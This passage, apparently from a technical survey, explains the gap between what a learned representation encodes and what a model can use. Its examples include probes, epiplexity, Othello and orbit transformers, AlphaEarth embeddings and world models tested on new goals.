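The sixteen coin flips show how much the two quantities can differ. The full sequence determines whether the number of heads is even, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A logistic classifier gives each flip a weight, adds up the weights of the heads and turns the total into a probability. Each flip on its own is unrelated to the answer, so the classifier's log loss cannot fall below the 1 bit of a pure guess, and the usable information is zero. The usable information rises to 1 bit if someone first counts the heads and records whether the count is even, although no processing of the flips can increase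 the mutual information.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt a message encrypted with RSA, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text. But a program that classifies ordinary text gets almost no information about the topic from the encrypted version.

For a user limited to V, the extra loss compared with the best prediction from the source has two parts:

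H_V(W|Z) − H(W|X) = I(X;W|Z) + [H_V(W|Z) − H(W|Z)].

Part of the error in predicting a new variable comes from information that the compressor discarded, which no predictor can recover. The other part comes from the predictor's difficulty in using the information that remains, and a better predictor may reduce it.

A probe's error mixes the two parts. Trying a more powerful probe helps separate them, but such a probe may compute much of the answer itself. Even a linear probe can mislead if there are enough features. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that arbitrarily complex targets become linearly readable from enough random features. A linear probe on a wide enough untrained network could tell whether the number of heads is even, although the network was never trained to count.

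### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a similar idea to training data. Their learner can run only programs that finish within a time limit. Among the programs P that assign probabilities to the data X, they take the one that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing power can find. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the learner.

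Suppose a secure generator stretches a secret key of 256 random bits into a million bits. The output has at most 256 bits of entropy, but it looks like a million random bits to a learner that cannot break the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that such data have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, by contrast, a short rule updates a grid of cells. A learner without time to simulate every step can still learn which shapes recur and how they move, and this knowledge may take more bits to write down than the rule.

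One rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under a model's training curve above its final loss. Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates track performance on later tasks and help explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. They warn that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task, because a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to that task.

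### Energy that a network encodes but ignores

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum from its current state. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. To test whether the network used the energy, they took the activations for one state, replaced the part that the probe used to estimate energy with the corresponding part from another state, and let the network finish its prediction. The change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy.

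They then trained a new output on the same frozen activations to predict the highest angle the pendulum will reach, which depends on its energy. With this output, the correlation was 0.97. This result is less surprising than the first, because the new output had to use the energy in some form. The test can also miss some uses of a quantity, since a network may store it in several places and the swap changes only one.

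The network was trained only to predict the next state. The energy could easily be decoded from its representation, but predicting the next state did not require it. In another experiment, several models encoded the right variable with an R² of 1.00. Because decodability was the same for every model, it could not predict their accuracy on unfamiliar data, but a measure of how much each model used the variable had a correlation of 0.97 with that accuracy.

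Language models show a similar gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read the relation between a concept and its broader category in all four models tested. In Qwen3 14B, however, editing the directions the probes found often had little effect on the words the model predicted. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found that robot models followed instructions more successfully when a probe could easily identify the target object, but acknowledged that this association does not establish a cause.

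### Board states and belief states

A model trained to predict the next step can still learn information about much more than that step. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs. The training data did not include the board or the rules, but a nonlinear probe predicted the board's state from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations as if a disc had been flipped, the model predicted moves legal on a board with that disc flipped.

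A linear probe for each disc's colour did much worse. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found that a linear probe works well if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc's colour depends on both who owns it and whose turn it is. Predicting colour from these means detecting whether two yes-or-no facts match, which linear probes do badly. The model had kept the colour information, but in a form that the first linear probe could not read well.

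In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues looked for *belief states* in transformers trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of the machine producing the sequence. One of their machines prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. The first bit of a cycle doesn't help predict the second, but it does help predict the third. Linear probes on the transformer's activations recovered the belief states, including differences between them that do not affect the next symbol's probabilities.

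### Asking an orbit model for forces

Standard probes do not show what a model will rely on when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an *inductive-bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some rules over others when it generalises from a few examples. The researchers choose a description of the underlying state, such as the board in Othello, and generate many small datasets whose answers depend only on that state. They train a separate copy of the model further on each dataset and compare the copies' answers on new inputs. If the model generalises by state, inputs with the same state should get the same answer, and inputs with different states should often get different answers.

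In their main experiment, the researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained copies of it on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

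Next, they asked for gravitational forces. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. The model predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly, even after training on 1% of the true values. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 other systems, then searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were nonsensical. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true state.

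The transformer's input may have lacked some of the necessary information. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The comparison model received the masses, while the transformer received only positions, rounded to about 0.014 times the Earth-Sun distance. Jupiter moves the Sun by only about a third of that. However, missing masses do not explain the poor force predictions within our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed. They also do not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the transformer could have calculated from its input.

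### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on five kinds of network trained to predict Othello moves. The table compares them with networks that had not been trained on games. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Network | Same board, same answer: untrained | Same board, same answer: trained | Different boards, different answers: untrained | Different boards, different answers: trained |
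|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on games made four of the five networks more consistent about identical boards, but made all five worse at telling different boards apart. The consistency score is the stronger evidence, because a network that based its answers only on the board would score 1 whatever rule it had learned. The score for telling boards apart can be low just because the network learned a simple rule that ignores most of the squares.

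The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. A network trained to draw the board often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. A summary made only for the query "which moves are legal now?" would group boards in the same way. A transformer can look back at every earlier move, so it does not have to keep the full board at each step.

The networks still had the complete list of moves during the further training, so no information about the board had been lost. But they did not rely on the board when they generalised. This matters in practice because the networks that did better on the inductive-bias probe also learned more easily to answer new questions about the board, such as which player has more discs.

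### How the training set-up changes what a model encodes

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the orbit model's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code. The model had to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its codes with an R² of only 0.86.

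Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits around a fixed sun, using ordinary numbers as coordinates. They added noise to the past positions, which taught the models to cope with their own errors. Then they varied how many past positions a model could see.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

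The model encoded the Newtonian force when it was given two positions and the Keplerian ellipse when it was given a hundred. The hundred-position model was more accurate at predicting future positions, which it was trained to do, but the force was harder to recover from it.

Both models had information about the force, which in these data depends only on the planet's current position. They differed in how easily a linear probe could read that information. Liu and colleagues did not test whether either model would apply what it encoded to a new task.

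### Mapping the Earth from 64 bytes

Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations turns a year of satellite and other measurements of each ten-metre square of land into a 64-byte vector. Google has published these vectors for 2017 to 2024 so that people can use them to make maps with simple predictors and a few labelled places.

Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, tested the vectors on 15 mapping tasks, including crops, tree types and changes in land use. With up to 300 labelled examples per category, the average error was 23.9% lower than that of the next-best method on each task. With ten examples it was 10.4% lower, and with one, about 4% lower.

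Training had partly covered some of these queries. One training target was a US land-cover map, and two of the tasks concern US land cover. The system also learned from Wikipedia articles matched with species sightings, which came from the same database as the tree labels. Training also included weather and soil data related to evapotranspiration, the water that land and plants release into the air. The vectors reached an R² of 0.58 on this variable, and no other method exceeded 0.2.

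Surface emissivity, which describes how well the ground radiates heat, is probably a better test of predicting an unanticipated variable, because none of the listed training sources maps it. AlphaEarth predicted it with an R² of 0.72, only slightly better than the 0.69 of MOSAIKS, a much simpler method.

A vector cannot contain more information about one place than the measurements that produced it. Simple predictors still did better with AlphaEarth's vectors than with direct summaries of the satellite images, so much of the system's advantage comes from making the information easier to use. The tests do not show whether the vectors lacked the information needed to explain the remaining 42% of the variance in evapotranspiration, or whether a simple predictor with a few hundred labels could not extract it.

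### Models that solve a task without predicting well

Evidence from video models is mixed. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed videos of possible and impossible events to V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting vectors for hidden parts of videos. Its prediction error was usually higher for the impossible events, although nobody had trained it to tell them apart. But Saman Motamed and colleagues found that video generators can produce realistic-looking scenes that violate basic physical principles.

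A world model for control has to predict the effects of actions as well. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared a model's predicted vectors with the vectors it computed after the actions had taken place. They tested three models on simple simulated machines. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn partly from rewards, while LeWM learns only to predict its own vectors. The table gives R² as a percentage for a cart that has to swing a pole upright. The researchers count a reward above 700 as high.

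| Model and input | 10 steps ahead | 30 steps ahead | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

Given an image and the velocities, TD-MPC2 solved the task even though its predictions 30 steps ahead were almost worthless. Other parts of the system, trained on rewards, compensated for the poor predictions. When the researchers removed those parts and planned with the predictions alone, the image-based versions did much worse on two of the three machines. A new goal would pose a similar problem, because the parts trained on the old reward might no longer help.

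LeWM had the opposite problem. Its predictions from an image and the velocities were good for 30 steps, but swinging up the pole takes longer. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. LeWM given the true state looks like an exception, since its predictions were nearly perfect and it solved the task.

One experiment tested for poor access by scrambling the true state with invertible layers that mix its coordinates nonlinearly. LeWM still solved the task after one layer, but not after two or three. The scrambled input contained all the original information, so LeWM failed because that information was hard to extract.

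Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, adds that a world model can learn a variable only if some training signal can identify it. If the model already learns the variable by reconstructing its input, a reward for learning it adds nothing.

### New goals in a familiar environment

Agents that are competent at enough goals must have accurate information about the effects of their actions, but a model trained on recordings of one task may not. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on new goals in the same environment. In the training task, Push-T, an expert moves a pointer to push a T-shaped block into place. In the new task, Avoid-T, the pointer must reach a target without touching the block. The recordings contain all the positions and movements needed for the new task, but often not in the combinations it requires.

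Far from the block, the expert nearly always moves towards it. A model can then predict the next state well without paying attention to the action, by learning

P(s′|s) = Σ P(s′|s,a) π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. To check for this, Nam and colleagues changed the action given to a model while keeping the state the same. The models' predictions changed less in states where the expert's behaviour was more predictable.

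The study tested five world models that work from images and three predictors that received the objects' true positions. With true positions, success stayed the same or improved on goals that required only free movement, but fell on every goal that required contact with objects. Prediction errors on the contact goals often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand.

The predictors failed even when given true positions, which contained everything they needed in a convenient form. Lost or hard-to-access information therefore cannot explain these failures. The recordings had too few examples of how objects respond to unfamiliar pushes, so models that made the same predictions on the training data could make different ones for these pushes.

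In a task about moving between two rooms, the image-based models' predictions were more accurate for the new goal than for the old one, but their plans succeeded less often. Planning still worked well with the predictors that used true positions. Every position in the new task had appeared in training, so unfamiliar images were not the cause. Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned vectors distort differences between positions that matter for planning.

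They also say that a model could handle new combinations if the next value of each variable depends on only a few others and training covers every combination of those few. The model then never has to go beyond its data, even if the complete situation is new. In open space, for example, the pointer's next position depends on its current position and the direction it is told to move, but not on the position of the block. During a push, it also depends on where the pointer touches the block and at what angle, so the recordings would have to cover many more combinations.
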